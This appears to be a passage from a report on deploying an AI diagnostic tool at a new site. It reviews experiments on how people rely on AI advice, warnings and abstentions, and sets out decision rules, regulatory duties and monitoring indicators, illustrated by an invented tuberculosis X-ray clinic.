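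Practice at finding errors seems a more direct approach. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports a study in which 234 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. An AI gave advice and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Participants judged ten reviews, did eight practice cases, then judged ten more. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set.

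In the practice cases, three of the four groups had to say whether the AI's advice was correct and fix misleading highlights. They then learned which mistakes they had missed. The other group saw the same eight reviews, but as ordinary cases without feedback.

The practice did not help. Average accuracy among people who practiced fell from 67% to 63%. When the AI's answer differed from their first answer, they switched to the AI's 28% of the time, down from 34%. The practice was meant to help them keep a correct first answer when the AI's advice was wrong, but they did so slightly less often afterwards, 61% of the time compared with 64% before.

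The changes did not differ significantly between the groups with practice and the group without it, so the decline doesn't prove that practice caused harm. Some of it could be due to tiredness or harder reviews. But He and colleagues found no sign of the improvement they had expected, and they suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early on may have put people off it.

The choice of practice cases could have contributed. The AI was wrong on half of them but on only a fifth of the others, so people may have come to think it was less accurate than it was. They already underestimated it before the practice, guessing on average that it had been right on about six reviews out of ten, and their guesses were about the same afterwards. A health service that trains staff on the tool's mistakes should therefore tell them how rare those mistakes are in normal use.

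The participants who were worst at the task, and so could have gained the most from the AI, underestimated it most. In the first set of reviews, the least accurate quarter guessed that it had been right on 4.7 out of ten, compared with 6.9 for the most accurate quarter. This could be because people judged the AI by whether it agreed with them, since someone who is often wrong will often disagree with an AI that is usually right. Or the least accurate participants may have scored badly because they distrusted good advice.

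People who get better at judging their own performance don't necessarily make better decisions. Shaoshan Liu also reanalyzed a logical reasoning experiment with 249 people, some of whom received a tutorial intended to help them judge their own performance. Among tutorial recipients who had misjudged it at first, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 to 1.14 answers. But the tutorial had no detectable effect on accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong. The estimated change was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.9 to 6.0, so a modest benefit or harm is possible.

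Liu and colleagues also found a gap between opinions and decisions in their recidivism tasks. Participants who could change a defendant's details and watch the AI's prediction change were more likely to call its help useful than those who saw only fixed highlights. But they were no more accurate, and they followed wrong predictions just as often. An operator who evaluates a training day with a satisfaction survey could easily mistake this kind of result for success.

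Telling people the model's accuracy was the only measure described here that clearly changed their behavior in a sensible direction. Lu and Yin's participants relied more on the 80% accurate model than on the 50% accurate one. The accuracy figure helped them decide how much to rely on the model overall, but they couldn't use it to identify which answers were wrong.

Onboarding could fill that gap by teaching new users where a particular model fails. Liu and colleagues' experiments offer only indirect evidence on this, because their training examples taught people how the model worked in general rather than which groups of cases it got wrong. Before the main task, most participants studied five or six examples chosen to show which features the model used, learned the correct answers and took short quizzes. In the recidivism tasks, no combination of training and live help significantly changed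 accuracy.

Someone also has to find a model's failures before staff can be taught about them, and the failures may be different at a new site. At the clinic, a silent trial might show that most false alarms are in people with scars from past tuberculosis. Staff could learn to ask every patient about past tuberculosis and to treat a flag as weaker evidence of active disease in those who have had it. They would not have to notice anything unusual about the X-ray or the score.

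This approach doesn't work for early disease, which staff can't recognize by asking questions. Telling staff that the tool sometimes misses early cases would be accurate, but it wouldn't help them choose which of the day's roughly 34 unflagged patients to test.

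## What warnings and abstentions do to people's decisions

Staff who can't tell which of a tool's answers are wrong might do better if software pointed out the doubtful ones. The software could show a warning beside the answer, or it could abstain, which means withholding the answer and telling the person so. Both methods are useful only if people respond sensibly. Few experiments have tested whether they do, and several of those used warnings that were far more accurate than a real detector's.

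### Correcting an AI's predictions

*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence for warnings. In three online experiments, people adjusted an AI's predictions. The AI made larger errors on unfamiliar cases, so people should have made larger adjustments there, but they adjusted familiar and unfamiliar cases too similarly.

Suppose an AI's estimates of waiting times are 2 minutes too low for ordinary patients and 10 minutes too low for unusual ones. Someone who adds 6 minutes to every estimate will be off by 4 minutes each time, but someone who sees only one kind of patient needs only one correction. In the first experiment, people who saw a mixture of cases were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than people who saw only familiar or only unfamiliar ones.

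In the second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar cases cut this deviation by an average of 35%. An "endorsement", a message marking familiar cases, cut it by 28%, and the two together cut it by 49%. If these participants started out as far off as those in the first experiment, then even with both messages they would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case. The messages also worked in the third experiment, which included cases just outside the range of the training data.

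These results probably apply better to a patient's age than to an X-ray. A program can check exactly whether an age is outside the training range, but the detectors that Gutbrod and colleagues tested on medical images missed half or more of the unfamiliar images that were close to the training data. People in these experiments could also respond to a warning by making a larger adjustment, but a nurse warned that an X-ray is unfamiliar can only accept or reject a yes-or-no answer, and still doesn't know whether that answer is wrong.

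### Scores that show how far to trust an answer

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was right on 32 of the 40.

| Help | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The AI's answer, and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
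| The AI's answer, and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| The AI's answer, and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. They also did slightly better than the AI alone, so they corrected more of the AI's errors than they introduced themselves.

The researchers chose the AI's eight wrong answers so that the displayed confidence or accuracy was appropriately low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. People who saw one of these figures followed the wrong answers less often when it was low, and more often when it was high, than people who saw only the AI's answer. So a warning system that misses an error can leave people worse off than no warning system. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which clinic staff rarely do.

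Park and colleagues converted an actual detector's output to a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 and ran an online study with 192 lay people. Each participant saw 24 simulated results from health apps, half of them with the score. People trusted results more when the score was high and less when it was low. The score also affected their willingness to make a medical decision, but less strongly.

The study did not measure whether participants made correct decisions. The scores also matched the quality of the inputs, so some participants may have been responding to a bad photograph rather than to its low score. Park and colleagues suggest assigning scores at random to measure their effect better.

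The name "confidence score" may also mislead people into reading the score as the chance that the answer is right, when it measures how familiar the input is. Any input that passed the detector's usual threshold got a score of at least 90. One detector passed about 90% of the images in the second skin collection, where the model was wrong on 26%. Even if the model was wrong on every image this detector flagged, about one image in six would have had both a wrong answer and a score of at least 90.

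### Alerts that doctors want

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed four radiologists and four other physicians mock-ups of a tool that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. One alert warned of unfamiliar input and appeared on X-rays that looked like children's. All four non-radiologists wanted this alert, but only one radiologist did, perhaps because radiologists depend less on the tool. Four of the eight physicians said they had disregarded the AI's suggestion because of the alert. One physician found it "more of a nuisance than anything", and another had to read it several times to understand it.

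A second study measured the accuracy of 33 radiologists and found no significant benefit from alerts, but it tested only alerts for very high or very low confidence. Radensky and colleagues left out the unfamiliar-input alert because it seemed to need redesigning and was less popular with radiologists. The result therefore can't show whether warnings about unfamiliar inputs work.

The study is also weak evidence against confidence alerts. On average, the radiologists were right on seven of the eight relevant X-rays before they saw the AI's suggestion, so they had little room to improve. The alerts also repeated information already on the screen, since a radiologist who sees a confidence of 51% can tell that it is low without a label.

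For unfamiliar inputs, Radensky and colleagues cite an experiment in which Suresh and others gave people information about a model's training data. When an image was abnormal, this information made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations but didn't make them more accurate, since people can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one.

### Doubting the right answers

A warning can make people more skeptical and still make their decisions worse. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

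Participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they were not choosing at random. But there was three times as much correct advice, so most of the advice they overrode was correct. Some participants also got extra detail about the advice or explanations of it. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI, but not in how well they told good advice from bad.

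The same could happen at the invented clinic, where the tool was wrong on 28% of unfamiliar X-rays. If staff reversed its answer whenever a perfect detector of unfamiliar X-rays raised an alarm, they would correct 28 errors per 100 alarms and introduce 72. An alarm is a good reason to get a second reading or a sputum test, but not to assume the tool is wrong.

### Hiding the answer

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer on doubtful cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI predicted whether each photograph contained an animal, and deferred to a person when its score fell in a range where people were more likely to be right.

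The experiment used 80 of these deferred photographs, chosen so that the AI was right on half. For each photograph, the 198 participants saw the AI's answer, a notice that the AI had deferred, both or neither. The table shows how often the participants were right. The approximate figures are calculated from averages reported by Bondi and colleagues.

| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
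| No notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they saw the notice without the answer. Compared with seeing neither, seeing only the answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the AI got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. People already tended to do well on the photographs the AI got right, so its answer could improve their accuracy less there.

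Bondi and colleagues think the notice may have made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each photograph. They also doubt that the same pattern will hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with different expertise.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support to that doubt. It examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which the model answered wrong. On those 76, people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answer more often than not. But seeing the output also made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model got right, so hiding it would have removed that benefit.

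### What clinicians do when the system abstains

Abstention can change which mistakes people make even if their overall accuracy stays about the same. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was making patients struggle to breathe. A patient could have any combination of the three or none.

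Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. Some, chosen at random, saw all three of the AI's predictions for each patient. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The results below are for the conditions the AI mostly got wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong AI predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
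| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Abstention recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost to wrong predictions. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 6 among physicians. This difference matters for a clinic run mainly by nurses, but the study was too small to test it for significance.

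Clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments when the AI abstained than when they worked without AI. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. An assurance argument is therefore uncertain if it relies on people acting during an abstention as they would without AI.

Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians to correctly answer a question about what deferral meant, but the clinicians still missed more cases. The predictions still on screen may also have drawn attention to other conditions. Tiredness could explain part of the change too, since everyone judged the patients without AI first.

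The missing prediction might also explain why Bondi and colleagues found an improvement over unaided work and Jabbour and colleagues didn't. People looking at wildlife photographs had one question to answer and saw no other AI predictions about the same picture. The clinic's tool likewise answers a single question, but staff are used to sending home patients it doesn't flag, so they could easily treat an abstention as a negative result.

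The abstentions in Jabbour and colleagues' system were also almost perfectly targeted, because the researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the right diagnoses. They hid 28 of 135 predictions, and the AI's average accuracy on those 28 was 10%. No detector at a new site can check predictions this way. If the clinic's tool abstained on the 100 unfamiliar X-rays in the earlier example, it would withhold 72 correct answers. Staff working without the tool would have to get more than 72 of the 100 right to do better than the tool alone.

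### How false alarms and misses change behavior

The experiments by Park and Jabbour and their colleagues took most people 15 to 20 minutes, but clinic staff might work with an alarm for years. Research on alarms in settings such as cockpits distinguishes two habits that can develop. Compliance is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance is taking no action when it is silent. (Over-reliance is a broader term.)

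False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed problems mainly reduce reliance. Very frequent false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding even to true alarms.

In *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, Schuler and Yang combined results from eight publications in which people used alarms while also doing another task. They counted how often people followed the alarm system without checking the underlying data, both when it sounded an alarm (compliance) and when it stayed silent (reliance). Compliance was about 8 percentage points lower when the share of alarms that were true was 10 points lower, and reliance was about 9 points lower when the share of silences that were correct was 10 points lower.

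At the invented clinic, about 87% of alarms are true if 30% of X-rays are unfamiliar, and about 25% if only 2% are. If the same relationship held there, compliance would be about 50 points lower when 2% are unfamiliar than when 30% are. The difference might be smaller, because staff can look at the X-ray themselves.

Even a true alarm could seem false to a nurse if a radiologist rereads the unfamiliar X-ray and agrees with the tool. If 2% of X-rays were unfamiliar and the error rates were those in the earlier example, the tool would have misread only about one in seven of the X-rays that set off an alarm.

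Staff would learn much less about the detector's misses than about its false alarms, because unflagged patients get no sputum test. Since undiscovered misses can't reduce their trust, staff might start ignoring alarms but still rely on the detector when it doesn't flag a patient.

### Is there a 70% threshold?

A common rule of thumb, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, is that people do better without an automated aid if it is right less than 70% of the time. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tested this figure with a more formal analysis of 12 studies. It estimated that aids start to help at 65% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. That interval includes 70%, but it is too wide to support a sharp cut-off.

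Other evidence roughly fits the rule but doesn't establish the exact threshold. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable helped people tell signals from noise, while an aid that was 60% reliable did not, so the threshold in their task could be anywhere between 60% and 85%. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at around 75% and add that below this level, people may continue to depend on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

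The threshold probably depends on how accurate people are without help. An aid that is right 70% of the time could improve the decisions of someone who is right 55% of the time, but it is much less useful to someone who is right 90% of the time.

Reliability also depends heavily on which cases one counts. Rein and colleagues examined software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above their confidence interval if they counted many aircraft pairs for which it had correctly given no warning, and below the interval if they counted none of these pairs.

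The invented clinic's detector has the same problem. When 2% of X-rays are unfamiliar, it is right about 947 of every 1,000, a reliability of about 95%. Excluding the 931 X-rays where it correctly raises no alarm, it is right about 16 of the remaining 69, or 23%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have a reliability of 98%. An operator should ask what share of alarms are true and what share of problems the detector misses, rather than rely on a single reliability figure.

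Rein and colleagues didn't find a reliable relationship between the share of alarms that were true and how much an aid helped, but 12 studies may be too few to reveal one. Schuler and Yang's results show that this share affects what people do, but not necessarily how good their decisions are.

### Wording and timing

A warning may help only if it gives people new information and they have a better option than following the AI, which could explain the mixed results. Behzad and colleagues' participants learned which answers to doubt, and could look again at the person's job and education. The radiologists who saw confidence alerts learned almost nothing new. When Jabbour and colleagues' AI abstained, clinicians had only their own judgment, which was right about two-thirds of the time. This explanation is a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways.

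Warnings from the clinic's X-ray software should probably give the reason and the next step, such as "This may be a child's X-ray. Ask a radiologist to read it." In Radensky and colleagues' study, participants mostly got little from longer versions of the alerts. One thought the wording of an alert about an odd explanation implied that the AI had reached "some brilliant conclusion", when the alert was meant as a reason for doubt. Many detectors give only a score, so the software may be unable to give a reason. It could then display "The tool may be unreliable on this X-ray" and still give the next step.

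For an abstention, the message might be "No result. This patient may or may not have tuberculosis. Take a sputum sample." Saying that the patient may or may not have tuberculosis may not be enough, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had confirmed that they understood something similar. The instruction to take a sample matters more because it doesn't depend on how the nurse interprets the missing result. None of these experiments tested such a message, so the clinic would have to try it with its own staff.

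Endorsements are riskier than warnings when they come from an image detector. A detector that misses half of the unfamiliar X-rays that resemble the training data would mark those X-rays as familiar, and staff might check them less carefully. Endorsements are easier to justify for facts that software can verify, such as the patient's age or the type of machine.

A simple alarm may also work better than a detailed score. In an experiment with loan specialists, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) replaced an AI's continuous risk score with a coarser signal, using a cut-off derived from a theory of how people use such scores. The specialists made better decisions with the coarse signal than with the full score or with no AI. Behzad and colleagues' participants, however, benefited from percentages, so the best format may depend on the task.

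The best time for a warning may depend on how much people trust the tool. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people followed wrong advice most often when they rated their trust at 9 or 10, and rejected good advice more often when their trust was low. These are correlations, but they suggest that warnings are most useful after a long run of good results. Another warning might lead someone who already distrusts the tool to ignore more of its correct answers.

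The order in which a nurse sees the warning and the model's answer could also matter. If "98% tuberculosis" appears before the warning, the number may already have influenced the nurse's decision. The results from Bondi and colleagues are a reason to show the warning first and reveal the answer only if the nurse asks for it, though the researchers didn't test that order.

When a site has many unfamiliar cases, warning staff about each one may be the wrong approach. If 11 of a clinic's 40 patients trigger a warning in one day, the nurse may soon start dismissing the warnings without reading them. The system could instead send a single message to the clinic's manager, who can look for the reason that the day's X-rays differ from those the developers tested.

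## Deciding to use, restrict or stop, and keeping the decision under review

A manager who learns that a quarter of the day's X-rays set off alarms still has to decide whether staff may use the tool tomorrow. The written conditions, the alarms and the silent trial provide evidence about different claims, and some of that evidence may conflict.

### Four outcomes

One way to decide is to list the claims the intended use depends on and classify each as valid, invalid or uncertain, as Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest. The claim in the worst state then determines the decision, because a low false-alarm rate doesn't help a patient whose tuberculosis the tool misses.

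| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Use | The evidence supports every claim that the use depends on |
| Use with limits | A claim is false or uncertain, but a limit keeps patients safe even if the claim is false |
| Silent trial only | A claim is uncertain, no limit covers the gap, and a trial could settle the question |
| Do not use | A claim is false and no limit covers the gap, or nobody can find out whether it is true |

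A limit can restrict which patients the tool is used for, what staff do with its output, or how much they rely on it without a second check. "Use with caution" isn't a limit, because two nurses could follow it and do opposite things.

These rules are a proposal, and an organization would have to set its own numbers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, found that UK and EU requirements include testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

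### Conflicting signs and missing information

Trial results checked against patients' true diagnoses should outweigh alarms, but only for the kinds of cases in the trial. If the tool does badly in the trial, the clinic should act on that result even if the number of alarms is normal. If the tool does well but there are many alarms, the next step is to check how it did on the X-rays that set them off. Suppose X-rays from 100 of the 380 trial patients set off alarms, and five of those 100 patients had tuberculosis. Even if the tool caught all five, the clinic could be 95% confident only that its sensitivity in this group is at least 55%.

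A written exclusion still applies even if the tool works well for everyone else. Good results for adults are weak evidence that it works for teenagers, and the developers may have had a reason for the exclusion that they didn't write down.

A nurse's worry is enough reason to pause the tool, but restarting it requires more than a nurse's confidence. A needless pause can delay someone's diagnosis, so every pause needs a deadline for reviewing it.

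If information about a claim is missing, the claim is uncertain. The acceptable risk then depends on what would happen to patients without the tool. Of 1,000 patients at the invented clinic, 50 have tuberculosis. A tool with 77% sensitivity would find 38 or 39 of them, which is far better than no screening but worse than a radiologist who finds 43.

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936, 2024), allows a similar comparison. A team whose AI replaces existing technology or human decisions may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. At the clinic, this would be a new argument with a lower requirement than 85%, and someone with the authority to accept that risk would have to approve it.

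### Why the fallback comes first

A decision to stop is only realistic if staff have another way to do the tool's work. Suppose the clinic's radiologist has time to read 15 X-rays a day. Without the tool, 25 of the day's 40 X-rays would go unread, or 125 a week, and a manager facing that backlog would look hard for reasons to keep using the tool. The clinic could see fewer patients or take sputum samples from everyone instead, but it would have to plan for either in advance.

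Engineers distinguish fail-safe systems, which shut down or fall back to something harmless after a fault, from fail-operational systems, which keep working. The *White paper* (2026) on transferring civilian research to defense gives aircraft with people on board as a case where a system may have to keep working. The clinic can switch its tool off, provided someone can do so in time.

The MOD requires teams to demonstrate that an AI behaves safely on inputs outside its operational design domain (ODD). It also wants training to include difficult cases that make people revert to other ways of working. Such training is a good idea for clinics too, because a fallback that nobody has practiced for a year may not work.

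The team has to set the decision rules, like the pass mark, before it sees the results, because after seeing one miss in 19 cases it can easily persuade itself that one miss was always acceptable. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, calls for an assurance plan that sets out how to maintain assurance over the system's life. That plan is a natural place to record the pass marks, the fallback and the names of the people who can invoke the fallback.

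### The clinic's decision

The invented health service starts with a silent trial in which everyone gives a sputum sample. Its plan lets it approve the tool only after the trial has included 135 adults with tuberculosis, and only if the tool missed at most 13 of them. The service also checks the results after 19 cases, but at that point it can only stop or restrict the tool, not approve it, so the tool has one chance to pass.

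On the first day there are 11 alarms among 40 patients, when two would be normal. Six are among the eight teenagers, whom the written conditions exclude. The other five are among the 32 adults, which would happen on only about 2% of days if the detector raised alarms at the same rate as on familiar X-rays. The adult alarm rate stays at about 16% for the rest of the trial. The portable machine is the most likely cause, though nobody has confirmed this.

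After 12 clinic days, the tool has missed one of 19 adults with tuberculosis. Its measured sensitivity of 95% is higher than at the hospitals, but with so few cases the true sensitivity may be as low as about 77%. A tool with a sensitivity of exactly 85% would miss no more than one of 19 cases about one time in five.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works for patients under 18 | Excluded in writing, many alarms | Uncertain |
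| The tool flags at least 85% of adults with tuberculosis | One miss in 19, many alarms | Uncertain |
| Most flagged patients have tuberculosis | About 29% at the clinic's prevalence | False |

The decision is to use the tool with limits. The clinic uses it only for adults, a person also reads every X-ray, and the trial continues with sputum samples from everyone. A flag alone is not enough to isolate a patient. Teenagers get a radiologist's reading and a sputum test instead.

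For now, the tool mainly helps the laboratory decide whose sputum to test first. Staff can see the scores, so the trial is no longer silent, but the scores don't affect who gets tested, so they can still be compared fairly with the test results. The person reading the X-ray records a judgment before seeing the score.

The second reading will matter more if the clinic later tests only people whom the tool or the reader flags. If the tool's sensitivity is 77%, the reader has to catch at least 8 of every 23 people it misses, or about 35%, for the two together to reach 85%. Even a good radiologist may not manage this, because the faint, early cases that the tool misses may also be difficult for a person. The trial can check by recording whether the reader caught each person the tool missed.

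Several things would change the decision:

- **Enough good results.** At about 1.6 adult cases a day, reaching 135 cases would take about 73 more clinic days. If the tool has missed no more than 13 by then, and the developers have explained the alarms, the clinic could drop the second reading for adults on this machine.
- **Too many misses.** A 14th miss before the 135th case means that the tool has failed the test, so the clinic stops using its scores. Four misses in the next ten cases would stop it sooner.
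- **A change to the system.** After a software update or a change of threshold or machine, the tool goes back to a silent trial. This applies even if the change is a repair that makes the alarms disappear.
- **Loss of a safeguard.** If the radiologist leaves, use of the tool stops until the clinic finds another.
- **Evidence on teenagers.** A successful test on 15- to 17-year-olds could bring them in. Younger children would need their own evidence, and the WHO recommendation doesn't cover them.

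### Who may decide

A nurse should be able to stop the tool without asking anyone. Whoever originally accepted the risk should decide whether to restart it or loosen a limit. JSP 936 shows how a large organization can assign that responsibility.

At the MOD, who must approve a project depends on its ethical risk, which includes the risk of physical harm. Projects with minor or moderate risk are approved within one part of the ministry, those with major risk go to a defense-wide body, and the most serious go to a top civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This could be a weakness when the safeguard is a person. A team that assumes staff will catch the AI's errors would get a lower rating and perhaps a more junior approver, even though many people in the experiments described earlier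 followed wrong advice.

Before anyone reuses a model, the directive requires the person who owns the risk to have enough information to understand it, including the model's assumptions, known errors and operational design domain. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system moves, the officer handing it over must make sure the new organization has clear lines of accountability, and the officer receiving it must understand and accept the risk. If a robot built for civilian use goes to the armed forces, the team must identify how military conditions differ and test for any drop in performance.

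A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that the senior officers don't test or certify systems, and that local teams manage most risks and pass the more significant ones upward. The process therefore depends on someone local noticing that a risk is significant.

The directive requires a team to get outside help when its own competence is insufficient. An operator without machine learning knowledge may not recognize that point, so it is safer to base the triggers on events that anyone can see. The clinic might call the developers when alarms stay high for a week without a known cause, and a statistician when two checks disagree or someone proposes changing a pass mark. If several misses involve the same kind of patient, a radiologist should look at the X-rays.

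Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) reviews the directive's requirements and identifies eight areas of difficulty in putting them into practice, including whether evidence and arguments are adequate and how people interact with AI. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, the paper concludes that the directive provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organizational skills to work.

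The Ministry of Defence (MOD) directive JSP 936 requires performance to be monitored "at an appropriate rate". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and says the requirement is not yet concrete. A clinic with the same wording could check its tool daily or once a year and claim to comply. MOD described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage" and mentioned gaps in skills and data management. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook that builds on the directive.

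### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. If the invented clinic were in the EU, the health service would be the deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The clinic could use them to answer several questions on its list of conditions.

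Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

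Article 26 sets no numerical threshold, so eleven alarms in a day may or may not amount to such a reason. A deployer that wrote down its own limits in advance can at least show why it stopped or continued.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which probably includes an X-ray tool.

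### Indicators that test the argument during use

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, introduced safety performance indicators (SPIs) to connect monitoring to the assurance argument. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. Crossing the threshold means that the claim no longer holds (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*). Ordinary performance figures, such as the number of patients screened per day, are not tied to safety claims in this way.

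Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting the model's low-confidence answers. The clinic might use two of each:

| Indicator | Threshold | Claim in doubt | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with tuberculosis whom the tool missed | 14 before the 135th case | The tool flags at least 85% of them | Lagging |
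| Adult alarms in a five-day week | 36 | The X-rays resemble those in the trial | Leading |
| X-rays read only after the reader saw the score | More than 5% in a week | A person checks each X-ray independently | Leading |
| Patients under 18 who received a score | One | The tool is used only for adults | Lagging |

The second threshold allows for the high alarm rate in the trial, which would produce about 25 alarms a week among 160 adults. If nothing changes, the count would reach 36 by chance in only 1% or 2% of weeks. The last two indicators test the safeguards instead of the model, because the decision to use the tool depends on those safeguards.

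### Updating confidence from monitoring data

An indicator with a threshold gives a yes-or-no signal. Some researchers want monitoring to update a numerical level of confidence in each claim, so that months of good results also raise that confidence.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use subjective logic, which divides opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With r favorable observations and s unfavorable ones, the shares are

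belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

They applied this to software that detects traffic cones at construction sites. In testing, the software detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty because the test data might have been poor.

During a simulated drive, a monitor checked ten video frames at a time. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames without a violation slightly raised belief in the claim that the detector performed well. Violations immediately moved some of that belief to disbelief.

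The penalty is deliberate, because simply adding seven good frames and three bad ones to the 2,440 test results would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, a drop too small to notice. In one scenario, the software missed several cones, probably because other objects hid them. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. By the end, both uncertainty and belief were lower than at the start.

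The size of the penalty depends on the window length, a choice that has little to do with safety. One violation in a window of ten frames gives a disbelief of 1/12, or about 0.08, while one in a window of 100 gives about 0.01. The method also assumes that the windows are independent, although consecutive frames often show the same cones.

CUBICS, the method from Herd and colleagues that keeps separate estimates for different situations, uses the same arithmetic without the penalty. In their test on driving images, the estimate for each situation is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), where r is the number of people detected and s the number missed.

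| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated share detected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog barely affects the combined figure because only 22 of the 24,650 people were in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues say this result would justify restricting use in such conditions or testing there first. Even with so few cases, a result this bad would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the true share were 65%. That calculation treats the 22 people as independent, but some may have appeared in the same photograph.

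When the weather is uncertain, CUBICS splits each observation across the possible weather categories. If there is an 80% chance of rain, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. In a test with wrong labels, counting results from clear days as fog results made the estimate for fog too optimistic, and the effect was stronger than in a category with more data.

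CUBICS never gives old results less weight than new ones. Suppose the clinic has checked 500 people with tuberculosis over a year and the tool found 460 of them, or 92%. A software update then cuts sensitivity to 70%. After 50 more cases, the combined estimate is still 90%. CUBICS also can't detect problems in situations that nobody thought to define, so it would miss a problem with scarred lungs if nobody records who has them.

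### Could an operator act on the output?

Both methods work only if someone can tell when the system was wrong. The cone simulation supplied the right answers automatically, and the driving images came with labels. The clinic would have to keep testing everyone's sputum, or at least a random sample of unflagged patients, long after the trial.

Belief figures are easy to misread. If a tool finds 800 of 1,000 people with tuberculosis, the formula gives a belief of about 0.80 in the claim that its sensitivity is at least 85%. A manager could read this as an 80% chance that the claim is true, when it is almost certainly false. The cone detector's figure has the same problem, because it is the share of cones detected, converted into a degree of belief in a claim about performance.

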